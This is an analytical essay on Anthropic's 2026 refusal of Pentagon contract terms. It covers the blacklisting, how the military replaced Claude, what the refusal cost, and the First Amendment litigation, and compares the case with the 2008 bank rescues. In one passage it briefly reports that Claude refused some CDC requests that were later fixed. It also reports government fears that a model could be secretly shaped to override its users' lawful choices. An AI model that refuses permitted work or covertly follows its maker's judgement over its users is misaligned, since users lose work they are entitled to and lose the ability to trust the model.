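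On 13 October 2008 the US Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, called the heads of nine large banks to Washington and told them to accept $125 billion between them. In return, the Treasury would get shares paying 5% a year, rising to 9% after five years, and the right to buy more shares at a fixed price. Richard Kovacevich, the chairman of Wells Fargo, objected that his bank did not need the money. According to Paulson's notes for the meeting, regulators would make any reluctant bank take it. All nine banks signed that day.

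The British government had announced its own plan five days earlier. HSBC declined public capital and put £750 million of its own money into its British business. Barclays also declined it and raised money from investors in Qatar and Abu Dhabi. The government ended up putting £37 billion into the banks in the worst condition, RBS, Lloyds TSB and HBOS.

Culpepper and Reinke attribute the difference to where the healthy banks expected to earn their money. HSBC earned most of its income outside Britain, so British regulators could threaten only a small part of its future income. Wells Fargo earned almost everything in the United States and JPMorgan Chase earned most of its income there, so neither could risk years of hostility from American regulators. Size can't explain the difference, because JPMorgan was about as large as HSBC. Nor can political connections, because American banks had plenty.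 Paulson used to run Goldman Sachs, one of the nine.

American taxpayers made a profit on the money their government put into banks, partly because it owned a share of the healthy ones, while British taxpayers lost money on their country's bank rescue.

The comparison covers one crisis, and HSBC turned down an offer of help, which is easier than disobeying an order. Woll (2016) agrees that lobbying cannot explain why rescues differed between countries, but puts more weight on the banks' disorganisation, arguing that they had the most power when they collectively did nothing and left the government to bear the cost. British banks' power also had limits, since regulators made them hold more capital after the crisis despite the industry's warnings that this would reduce lending.

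The bank rescues suggest that the ability to do business elsewhere matters more than size alone. Anthropic resembles HSBC in its role as a supplier to the US government, since less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue comes from government contracts. But it resembles Wells Fargo in its exposure to American law, because its headquarters and much of its computing power are in the United States, and American export rules can stop it selling its models abroad. This fits its behaviour in 2026, when it refused the Pentagon's contract terms but obeyed the Commerce Department's export control. The two demands also differed legally, since a company may turn down a contract but must obey a valid order.

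Other AI companies have less freedom to refuse, even as suppliers to the government. SpaceX, which merged with xAI in February 2026, depends on federal agencies for its rocket business, so a dispute with the government over an AI model could cost it much more than an AI contract.

### How long it took to replace Claude

The Pentagon's removal of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, is the best available test of how easily a government can replace a leading AI supplier. The removal began after Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic started from a strong position because, in early March 2026, it was the only AI company with models in use on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

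This did not deter officials. A source told Axios that senior defence officials had been frustrated with Anthropic for some time and welcomed the chance to pick a public fight (*Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*, 2026).

On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The order covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. CBS News reported that she would consider exemptions only for critical work with "no viable alternative".

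Some contractors expected the change to take much longer. Joe Saunders, who runs the security company RunSafe, said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Staff had gone back to Microsoft Excel for some tasks Claude had done. Others delayed the switch, and one federal agency's technology chief was counting on the two sides to settle. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* estimated that the technical swap would take minutes but that retraining users would take much longer.

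Davies issued a second order on 2 April that pushed the deadline back slightly, to 29 September, and the Air Force took until 21 May to pass it on in a memo of less than a page (Breaking Defense, 2026, *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1*). In mid-June the Pentagon announced that at least two-thirds of its AI workflows had moved (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*). On 10 September its technology chief, Emil Michael, put the share at about 90% (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

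The process took about seven months, well under Saunders's estimate and quick for a military that had built Claude into its intelligence and targeting software.

The harm from the change is harder to judge. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, the technology chief of the data company Palantir, said in October that the change had had no operational impact. But he had good reason to say so, because Palantir makes Maven, the targeting software that had used Claude, and sells customers the ability to switch between models. An unnamed official told Vincent that work that took 20 minutes with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. The official blamed this on the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, which did not let users build agents or connect AI to their email, rather than on the replacement models.

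Anthropic therefore had leverage for a few months and then lost it. It didn't use the strongest form, which would have been to cut the military off at once. Amodei instead offered to keep supplying Claude during the transition.

The Pentagon could switch because other models were available. Stan reported that the Pentagon was using models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, as well as open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves. Michael told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of what happened with Anthropic. If the Pentagon keeps several suppliers, the next company to refuse will have less leverage than Anthropic did. One company's refusal can cause months of disruption, but it can't stop a government from doing something that another capable supplier will help with.

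Anthropic's ability to pay for lawyers did not change this. By the time a federal judge ruled in its favour in August, the Pentagon had already moved most of its work elsewhere. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that an appeals court upheld the blacklisting the following month. Anthropic could afford the lawsuits and the loss of the contract, but it did not regain the Pentagon as a customer.

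Disagreement among officials can give a large company some protection. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, reported that the administration did not entirely agree about Anthropic. The Pentagon official was responding to comments by Howard Lutnick, whose Commerce Department had restricted the company's exports in June.

### Whether a state would accept a refusal

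Dwarkesh Patel predicts that most technology companies would drop the Pentagon before their AI supplier. If he is right, commercial customers give AI companies a good deal of power, but only if those customers have to choose. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, he writes that once AI is everywhere, it is not clear these customers could keep Claude out of their Pentagon work. If Amazon used Claude to write the code for its cloud services, for example, the services it sold to the Pentagon would contain that code too.

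The first companies to choose between Claude and the Pentagon sided with the Pentagon. Ten start-ups backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures stopped using Claude for defence work, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. But Patel was writing about companies that barely need the Pentagon, and most of J2's companies have large defence contracts.

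Those companies have not had to choose. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, first declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon later narrowed the ban to work on defence contracts, a change Breaking Defense attributes to legal problems with the original announcement. Amazon and others could therefore keep Claude for their civilian customers, so Patel's prediction remains untested.

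Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, doubted that a state would let a company use this kind of power. Amodei had compared AI to nuclear weapons when arguing that the United States should keep advanced chips from China, and Thompson extended the comparison. He argued that international law depends on power, and that a few capabilities, such as nuclear weapons, are powerful enough to limit what even the United States can do. If a private company developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, he wrote, the government "would absolutely be incentivized to destroy that company" (quoted in Gruber, 2026). Thompson also objected that voters cannot remove Amodei as they can a president.

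Stratechery's *Higher Powers and Lower Macs* summarises Thompson's view that Anthropic's concerns were legitimate but its position "intolerable". According to TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026), he was describing how states behave, not endorsing the Pentagon's conduct. His prediction could be accurate even if it would be wrong to destroy the company.

Patel agreed that a government would not accept a private veto over nuclear weapons if only one company could build them, but he gave two reasons why AI is different. First, a nuclear bomb does one thing, while AI resembles industrialisation, which changed the whole economy. By Thompson's logic, governments during the industrial revolution could have seized any factory whose owner refused their terms. Patel thought governments should instead ban particular destructive uses of AI, as they did with the weapons that industry made possible. Second,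 several companies can build advanced AI, so a government that dislikes one company's terms can sign a contract with another.

Patel's second reason is a good argument against coercing a company, but it also means that the company's refusal achieves less. Patel accepted this, and expected that by 2028 a government could use an open model for surveillance that every leading company had refused to assist. An irreplaceable company would have far more leverage, but officials would also have far more reason to take control of it, and Patel did not think such a company should stay in private hands. The power to refuse may therefore be greatest when replacing a company is expensive but possible.

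Patel also thought the Pentagon could reasonably have simply declined to buy from Anthropic. He said a military can't give a supplier a "kill switch" over technology it relies on. Officials who think this way will avoid depending on a company with red lines, so the company may never gain much leverage over them.

### Staff and customers

Project Maven began as a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage with AI. After Google's part in it became public in 2018, thousands of employees signed a letter asking the company to stay out of "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google told staff it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. It also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, a pledge it dropped in 2025.

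The protest changed Google's conduct, but giving way cost the company little. Google valued the contract at about $9 million, though managers had hoped it would grow, and its parent company's revenue that year was about $137 billion. The Pentagon continued the work with other suppliers, and Maven became the Palantir software from which the Pentagon removed Claude in 2026.

Employees tried again during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In late February 2026, hundreds of Google employees and dozens at OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*. They asked their companies to stand together and refuse to let the military use their models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing people without human oversight. In April, hundreds of Google employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to keep the company out of classified military work.

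The employees' letters changed little. OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting. It soon added wording against domestic surveillance to the deal, but customers and outside critics were also complaining, so it is hard to say how much the employees contributed. Google went ahead with military work, and its models were among those that replaced Claude.

The 2026 signatories asked for something harder than their predecessors had. In 2018 Google could satisfy its staff by giving up one small contract, but in 2026 the companies would have had to refuse together, even though each could win business by agreeing when the others refused. Even if Google and OpenAI had both refused, the Pentagon could have turned to xAI. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reported that xAI had already accepted any "lawful" use and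 had just become the second company to get approval for classified work.

Employees may have had more influence in court. In March, more than 30 people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Later that month, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures, citing warnings from outside parties that the punishment would discourage open discussion of AI safety.

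Customers rewarded Anthropic, at least briefly, making Claude the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store just after the company's break with the Pentagon. But those downloads were free, and Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses, some of which may prefer a supplier that gets on with the government.

### Where the two arguments make different predictions

Both arguments predict that a company will rarely defy a government that controls most of its future income, so finding this pattern wouldn't help us tell which is right. Their predictions differ more on how a company's behaviour should change when its circumstances change.

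| Change | If growth mainly brings dependence | If growth mainly brings leverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A company commits to data centres that still need permits | It criticises and refuses officials less | It refuses more, because officials want the investment |
| A rival releases an equally good model | Its behaviour changes little | It gives in more often |
| A government comes to rely on one company's model | The company becomes more careful to protect the relationship | The company refuses more, and officials punish it less |
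| Officials threaten a large company | The company gives way | Officials narrow or drop the threat |

Anthropic's dispute is mixed evidence for the leverage argument. The company refused when the Pentagon relied on it most, as the argument predicts, but officials punished it anyway. They later narrowed the ban on contractors, though legal problems alone could explain that.

Rivals' releases are the most useful test, because they happen every few months and a company can't choose when they come. If companies usually give in to officials soon after losing their lead, leverage probably let them refuse before.

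## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms and what it cost

Anthropic had worked with the American military for about two years when it refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026. The limits it refused to drop had applied since that work began. Intelligence and defence agencies started using Claude in 2024, and Anthropic later built them a separate version, Claude Gov, with looser rules than those for ordinary customers. Agencies could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

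These rules were only promises in a contract. According to Judge Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor enforce the rules technically. At first the Pentagon did not treat the rules as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

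### From contract to blacklisting

The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, an AI platform for Pentagon staff. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to replace its rules with an "all lawful uses" term, which would let the department use Claude for anything the law allows. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two red lines. From December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, exchanged arguments and draft wording by email. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the demand general policy, telling officials to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services.

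Both sides soon argued in public too. In January Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against democracies abusing AI. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars".

On 24 February Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, met Hegseth. According to Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and from other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government make companies fill its orders, to get Claude without the limits.

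The Pentagon then sent new contract wording overnight. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the wording made "virtually no progress" and included legal language that would let the department ignore the safeguards whenever it liked. On 26 February, Amodei (2026) publicly refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, writing that "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request".

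At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments that relied on it six months to do so. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and his ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic.

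The formal designation was dated 3 March, and the letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal. On 9 March Anthropic sued in both San Francisco and Washington, because Hegseth had used two laws that are challenged in different courts.

### The two sides' reasons

The Pentagon's main argument was that the elected president and Congress should decide how the military operates. If a supplier adds its own limits to those set by law, unelected executives get a say in how the country fights. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with the administration, made a practical case for this view in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), arguing that the military faces uncertainty when a critical supplier "reserves control over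 lawful military uses of its technology".

As an example, Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. If that is what they meant, a commander had good reason to object, since an officer under attack can't wait for a supplier to answer. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei told the department before the blacklisting that the company had no objection to it. The government's lawyers also cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it on a fix.

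The fear that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a battle was less well supported. The company gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it can't access or change a model once the Pentagon has installed it. But Anthropic trains each new version, and the government's lawyers argued that it could secretly build its own moral judgements into one beforehand. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every version before using it, which makes such tampering harder but can't rule it out.

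Amodei argued that the law was too weak a limit on surveillance because it had not caught up with AI. Agencies can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a powerful model could combine these into a full picture of every American's life. His main worry about fully autonomous weapons was that current models made too many mistakes to choose targets alone and would endanger American troops as well as civilians. He accepted that such weapons might one day be vital to national defence, and said that Anthropic had offered to help make them more reliable. Better models could therefore remove much of his objection to the weapons, but would strengthen his objection to surveillance.

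The Pentagon said it did not want to do either thing. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department had no interest in it, according to the German broadcaster DW. He called the demand for all lawful uses a "simple, common-sense request", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. If he was right, Anthropic's red lines would not have prevented anything the military wanted to do.

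Anthropic and the Pentagon probably could not agree because the disputed words have no settled meaning. Buying location data on millions of people might be mass surveillance to Amodei and lawful intelligence work to a Pentagon lawyer. Anthropic's wording would have allowed the company to object, while the Pentagon's would have left the decision to the government alone. Hegseth also had to consider other AI companies, which would have asked for any exceptions Anthropic got.

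The Pentagon's argument is a good reason for it to buy from another company, and Amodei accepted that it had the right to do so. But the argument does little to explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude, or why a company that makes aircraft parts for the military shouldn't use Claude to answer emails from airlines.

### What the refusal cost

The contract itself was a minor loss. It was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, which was running at about $14 billion a year when the company refused the Pentagon's terms.

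Other agencies began dropping Claude within days. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, removed it from its shared AI platform on the day of the president's order. The Treasury, the State Department, Health and Human Services, Veterans Affairs and Homeland Security ended access or began to, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The agency responsible for nuclear warheads issued stop-work orders. These customers probably paid little, because Anthropic had offered Claude to all three branches of government in August 2025 for a nominal $1. The company had hoped the offer would lead to larger contracts, so its main loss was a better chance of winning them.

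The largest figure is an estimate from Anthropic's executives, who told the court in March that if the full set of measures stood, the company could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its 2026 revenue. They had an incentive to make the harm look large, since they were asking a judge to stop it. The full measures also lasted less than a month before Lin suspended them on 26 March, although the designation under the other law stayed in force.

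In September, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that the designation had already cost it billions in lost business. Business Standard reported that the company told investors only that it might lose material revenue. Lawyers word most risk warnings this cautiously, so the two statements don't conflict. Still, lost sales don't appear in a company's accounts, so outsiders can't check the claim of billions.

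There is firmer evidence that customers became nervous. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with fears about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, so the damage had spread beyond defence. But most of these businesses only asked questions and may remain customers.

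The dispute also led 1789 Capital, a venture capital firm with ties to Donald Trump Jr., to back out of investing several hundred million dollars in Anthropic. This probably hurt the firm more than Anthropic, which investors valued at $380 billion in February 2026 and which later planned to go public at more than three times that valuation.

Anthropic's revenue nevertheless rose to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The refusal could still have cost it money, because the total doesn't show what Anthropic would have earned without the dispute. If the dispute cost it $1 billion that quarter, for example, revenue would otherwise have been $18 billion, and growth would have been about thirteenfold instead of twelvefold, a difference nobody could detect from the total alone.

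Anthropic was paying high prices for extra computing power at the time, which suggests that it had more demand than it could easily serve. It could therefore sell any capacity that one customer gave up to others, which may also have made the loss harder to see in its growth. The refusal won Anthropic some admirers as well, so part of the growth may even be due to the dispute.

Amodei had to decide in February, before he knew how the year would go. He was risking billions of dollars at a company then taking in about $14 billion a year. Its later revenue shows that Anthropic could afford to refuse while its products were selling very well, but a company with flat sales might not have survived the same treatment.

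### Who supported Anthropic in court

Almost all the amicus briefs (arguments from people who are not parties to a case) filed in the Washington case supported Anthropic. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists fifteen for Anthropic on 22 April and one for the Pentagon, from Thayer, the following day. Anthropic's supporters included former secretaries of the armed services, 149 former judges, the American Civil Liberties Union and a group of Catholic theologians. Dwarkesh Patel, who analysed the dispute, also signed a brief supporting the company.

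Many of these people had little to lose. Retired officials don't need Pentagon contracts, and civil liberties groups often sue governments. The libertarian Cato Institute and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, both backed the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed in San Francisco. Their agreement suggests that the case worried people with different politics, but it is weak evidence of whether businesses would defy the government.

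Companies and their staff took more of a risk. Microsoft filed a brief in its own name in San Francisco, although it sells a great deal to the Pentagon. It was also protecting its own interests, since it had invested in Anthropic and used Claude in some of its products. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in a personal capacity in March and again in April, and risked annoying their employers, which were competing for the work Anthropic had lost. OpenAI said publicly that the government should not have designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, but neither OpenAI nor Google filed a brief in the Washington case.

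Most of the industry spoke through trade associations. TechNet (2026) filed a joint brief with three other groups, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon. A joint brief is safer than a separate one because officials can't easily punish a whole industry. It also fits Emerson's advice that weaker parties join forces.

In San Francisco, associations representing government contractors described cancelled contracts and frozen partnerships, and feared that officials could do the same to their members without any hearing. A business could share that fear even if it thought Anthropic's red lines were foolish. The support therefore shows that large companies will defend a competitor against a punishment they might face next, but not that they would have refused the Pentagon's terms themselves.

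### A partial thaw

Relations with the rest of the government began to improve within weeks. On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a programme that uses its new Mythos model to find and fix weaknesses in important software. It briefed officials from several agencies before letting outsiders use the model, and offered free help to national security customers. On 17 April Amodei met senior White House officials in talks Anthropic called "productive and constructive". By then, according to news reports that the company gave the court, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos.

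The June export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were a setback for Anthropic, and Hegseth celebrated. Fortune reported that he wrote of throwing the company out, "Every passing day proves why that was the right move." By early July the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and Anthropic had switched the models back on.

Curi reported that personality differences under Amodei's leadership had made the clash worse, and that Anthropic was giving Tom Brown, another co-founder, a larger role in its dealings with the White House. On 2 September the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said, "We trust Anthropic," and added, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." Michael responded the next day that Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk for the Pentagon and its contractors.

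The two statements were compatible, since Lutnick was talking about trust and Michael about a legal status. But the speed of the correction suggests that the Pentagon did not want anyone to think the quarrel was over. Lutnick's trust was also conditional on the company having complied.

The courts had split over the two designations, and one survived by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court in Washington to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November, with the request still undecided, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings in favour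 of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

As December 2026 approached, Anthropic was on workable terms with the White House and the Commerce Department but still shut out of the Pentagon. It warned in its prospectus that the government could again impose measures like the June controls.

### What Anthropic did not refuse

Anthropic's defiance was narrow. Amodei's February statement listed military work he was glad to support, including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. He called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy. In June an interviewer asked him about a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Amnesty International described as an unlawful American attack that killed 156 people, 120 of them children. He said Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in the strike, but that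 such use would not have crossed the company's red lines.

The company also kept trying to win government work. Amodei wrote that his "strong preference" was to keep serving the Pentagon with the two limits in place, and he was still negotiating after the president's order. This suggests that Anthropic did not want to distance itself from the military, since the order had given it a chance to leave.

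The case is strong evidence for one premise of the argument that growth makes companies dependent, which is that officials punish companies that displease them. It is weaker evidence for the conclusion. Hegseth's order to contractors openly put pressure on Anthropic's partners, and Anthropic still refused the Pentagon's terms. But it became more careful in its tone after the punishment. In March, a journalist published Amodei's angry internal memo about the Pentagon and OpenAI, and Amodei apologised for its tone within days. The free help with Mythos and the larger role for Brown followed. None of this changed the red lines. This fits the idea that dependence discourages criticism before it discourages refusal, though a sensible company might also try to calm a quarrel simply because it was interfering with its work.

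The government's interest in Mythos supports the leverage argument better than the Pentagon's use of Claude did. In February Trump wrote of Anthropic's technology, "We don't need it, we don't want it". Seven weeks later, his officials were discussing how to use Mythos, the company's newest model. The Pentagon could find other suppliers for the work Claude did, but officials apparently thought Mythos offered something they could not easily get elsewhere. Another possible explanation is the court order of 26 March, which had suspended the president's ban and made it easier for civilian agencies to return. But the order did not require any agency to return, and the model's usefulness gave them a reason to do so.

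Anthropic already had its red lines in 2024, when it was a small fraction of its later size, so growth did not create them. Its leaders told the court that dropping them would betray the company's founding purpose. A larger company with other founders might have signed. Size mattered more after the refusal, because by 2026 Anthropic had enough private customers to lose the government's business and keep growing. If the Pentagon had made the same demand in 2024 and frightened away the same share of customers, Anthropic might have had to choose between its red lines and its survival.

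## When a government may punish a company that disagrees with it

A company considering opposing an official has to guess how much harm the official can do before a court intervenes. If courts reliably undo retaliation, defiance costs little more than lawyers' fees and the business lost before the company wins.

Suppose a punishment costs a company $100 million a month and would last three years unless a court lifted it, for a total of $3.6 billion. If the company has a 60% chance of winning in court after six months, its expected loss falls to $1.8 billion. If the court took only one month, the expected loss would still be $1.5 billion. If the court took six months but the company's chance of winning was 90%, the expected loss would be $900 million. In this example, the better chance of winning reduces the expected loss more than the faster decision does. Anthropic's lawsuits gave other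 companies little reason to feel sure of winning, since within a month two courts reached opposite conclusions about much the same conduct.

### Declining to buy, excluding and punishing

An official who cancels a contract could have at least three different reasons. The official may want another supplier. The Supreme Court held in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940) that the government, like a private buyer, can generally choose whom it deals with and on what terms. The official may think the product is a security risk, and Congress has passed laws for excluding such suppliers. Or the official may want to punish the supplier for something it said. The First Amendment's protection of free speech forbids this, even if the official could lawfully have cancelled the contract for another reason.

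Hardly anyone in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon contests these principles. Judge Rita Lin, who ruled for the company in San Francisco, accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier. Thayer, who supports the Pentagon, wrote that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business". They disagree about which of the three things the Pentagon was doing.

### How courts decide whether officials punished speech

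The main case on government contractors' speech is *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996). Keen Umbehr hauled rubbish for Wabaunsee County in Kansas and often criticised its commissioners at public meetings and in local newspapers. The commissioners ended his contract in 1991. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing their contracts in retaliation for speaking about matters of public concern. Contractors have weaker protection than ordinary citizens, because judges weigh their speech against the government's interests as a customer.

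The court decided *O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake* on the same day. Northlake, Illinois, kept a list of towing companies that it called in turn. It removed O'Hare from the list after the owner refused to donate to the mayor's campaign and supported his opponent. The justices held that the city could not punish a contractor for its political loyalties. Amodei suspected that officials disfavoured Anthropic partly because it had not donated to Trump. *O'Hare* would be the closest precedent for a claim on that ground, but Lin did not decide Anthropic's case on it.

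Umbehr and O'Hare both had existing business with the government. The court left open whether companies bidding for new contracts have the same protection, which matters to AI companies because the next contract is often worth far more than the current one.

A company that claims retaliation has to show three things:

1. It said something that the First Amendment protects.
2. The official's response would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again.
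3. The speech was a substantial reason for the response.

The government can still win by showing that it would have done the same thing anyway. Suppose a city drops a cleaning company that has criticised the mayor and also left the floors dirty. The city wins if it shows that it would have dropped any company for work that bad, not merely that it could have.

Other cases deal with pressure on a company's partners. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent a distributor lists of books it thought unsuitable for young people and reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited to ask what he had done about the lists, and he stopped selling the books. The commission had no power to ban books, but the Supreme Court treated its conduct as censorship. The Court also let the publishers sue, even though the threats had gone to the distributor.

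The court applied the same idea in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that Maria Vullo, then New York's financial regulator, had offered to go easy on the insurance market Lloyd's over unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with the NRA. The justices held unanimously that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a company and urge others to avoid it, but they may not threaten to use their powers against those who refuse. Courts distinguish persuasion from threats by considering the official's tone, the official's power over the listener, whether the listener felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

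### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth excluded Anthropic under two laws that give the danger similar names but define it differently. Congress passed the older one, section 3252 of title 10, in 2010 because it was worried about attacks on military computer systems. It covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. Before excluding a supplier, the defence secretary must consult procurement officials and conclude in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also tell Congress which other measures he considered.

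The newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets the head of an agency exclude a supplier from that agency's purchases under section 4713 of title 41. The section covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. The official therefore doesn't have to identify an adversary, and a judge could read "manipulate" more broadly than "subvert". The supplier normally gets notice and 30 days to respond before being excluded, but the agency can postpone this if national security urgently requires it.

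Congress requires challenges under section 4713 to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Section 3252 has no such rule, so Anthropic challenged that designation, the president's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors in an ordinary trial court in San Francisco. The government's appeal from San Francisco then went to a third court, the Ninth Circuit, as the law firm Jones Walker explained.

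### The San Francisco judgment

Lin's preliminary injunction of 26 March suspended the president's order, Hegseth's ban and the section 3252 designation while the case continued. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from lawfully switching to other suppliers. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

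On 27 August Lin made her decision final in a judgment for the US District Court for the Northern District of California. She held that all three measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech and that the government should have given the company notice and a chance to respond. She also found that Hegseth's ban and designation broke the laws on how agencies act, and that nine agencies, including the Pentagon, the Treasury and the State Department, had unlawfully ordered an end to their use of Claude.

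The government won on some claims. Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had no power to issue his order. She ruled for four agencies on every claim because they had not taken part, and for five others on one claim because they had taken only interim steps.

The government's whole written explanation for its measures was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He dated it 2 March, one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael's office supplied it instead. The six identical letters Hegseth sent to congressional committees did not discuss less intrusive measures.

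Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin saw this as direct evidence that officials were reacting to speech. The government's main fear also changed during the case. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation. A week later he did not repeat this claim, and the government went on to argue that the company might tamper with a future version of Claude.

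The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to stop contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. At a hearing, its lawyer would not say whether cancelling a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment.

The hardest issue was whether the Pentagon would have done the same if Anthropic had refused its terms without saying so publicly. The government said it would have. Lin disagreed, because Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years and nobody had recorded a concern about supply chain risk until the argument became public. But events would have looked much the same if Hegseth had cared only about the "all lawful uses" term. On 24 February he had threatened the designation if Anthropic did not accept that term, and he carried out the threat when it refused.

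Lin's conclusion is more convincing for the wider measures, because a dispute over military contract terms does little to explain them. The president and Hegseth also announced these measures in posts that attacked the company's politics and attitude. The refusal alone more easily explains the narrower decision to remove Claude from Pentagon systems.

Lin decided to cancel Hegseth's measures and to issue a permanent injunction, leaving the exact terms to a separate order. She thought the injunction was needed because agencies could otherwise go back to following the president's order. She refused the government's request to delay the injunction by a week. But she left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

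### The appeals court's ruling

The D.C. Circuit had been less sympathetic from the start. On 8 April three judges refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while they considered the case, though they agreed to hear it quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, they thought the exclusion threatened one company with limited financial harm, whereas suspending it would have judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war.

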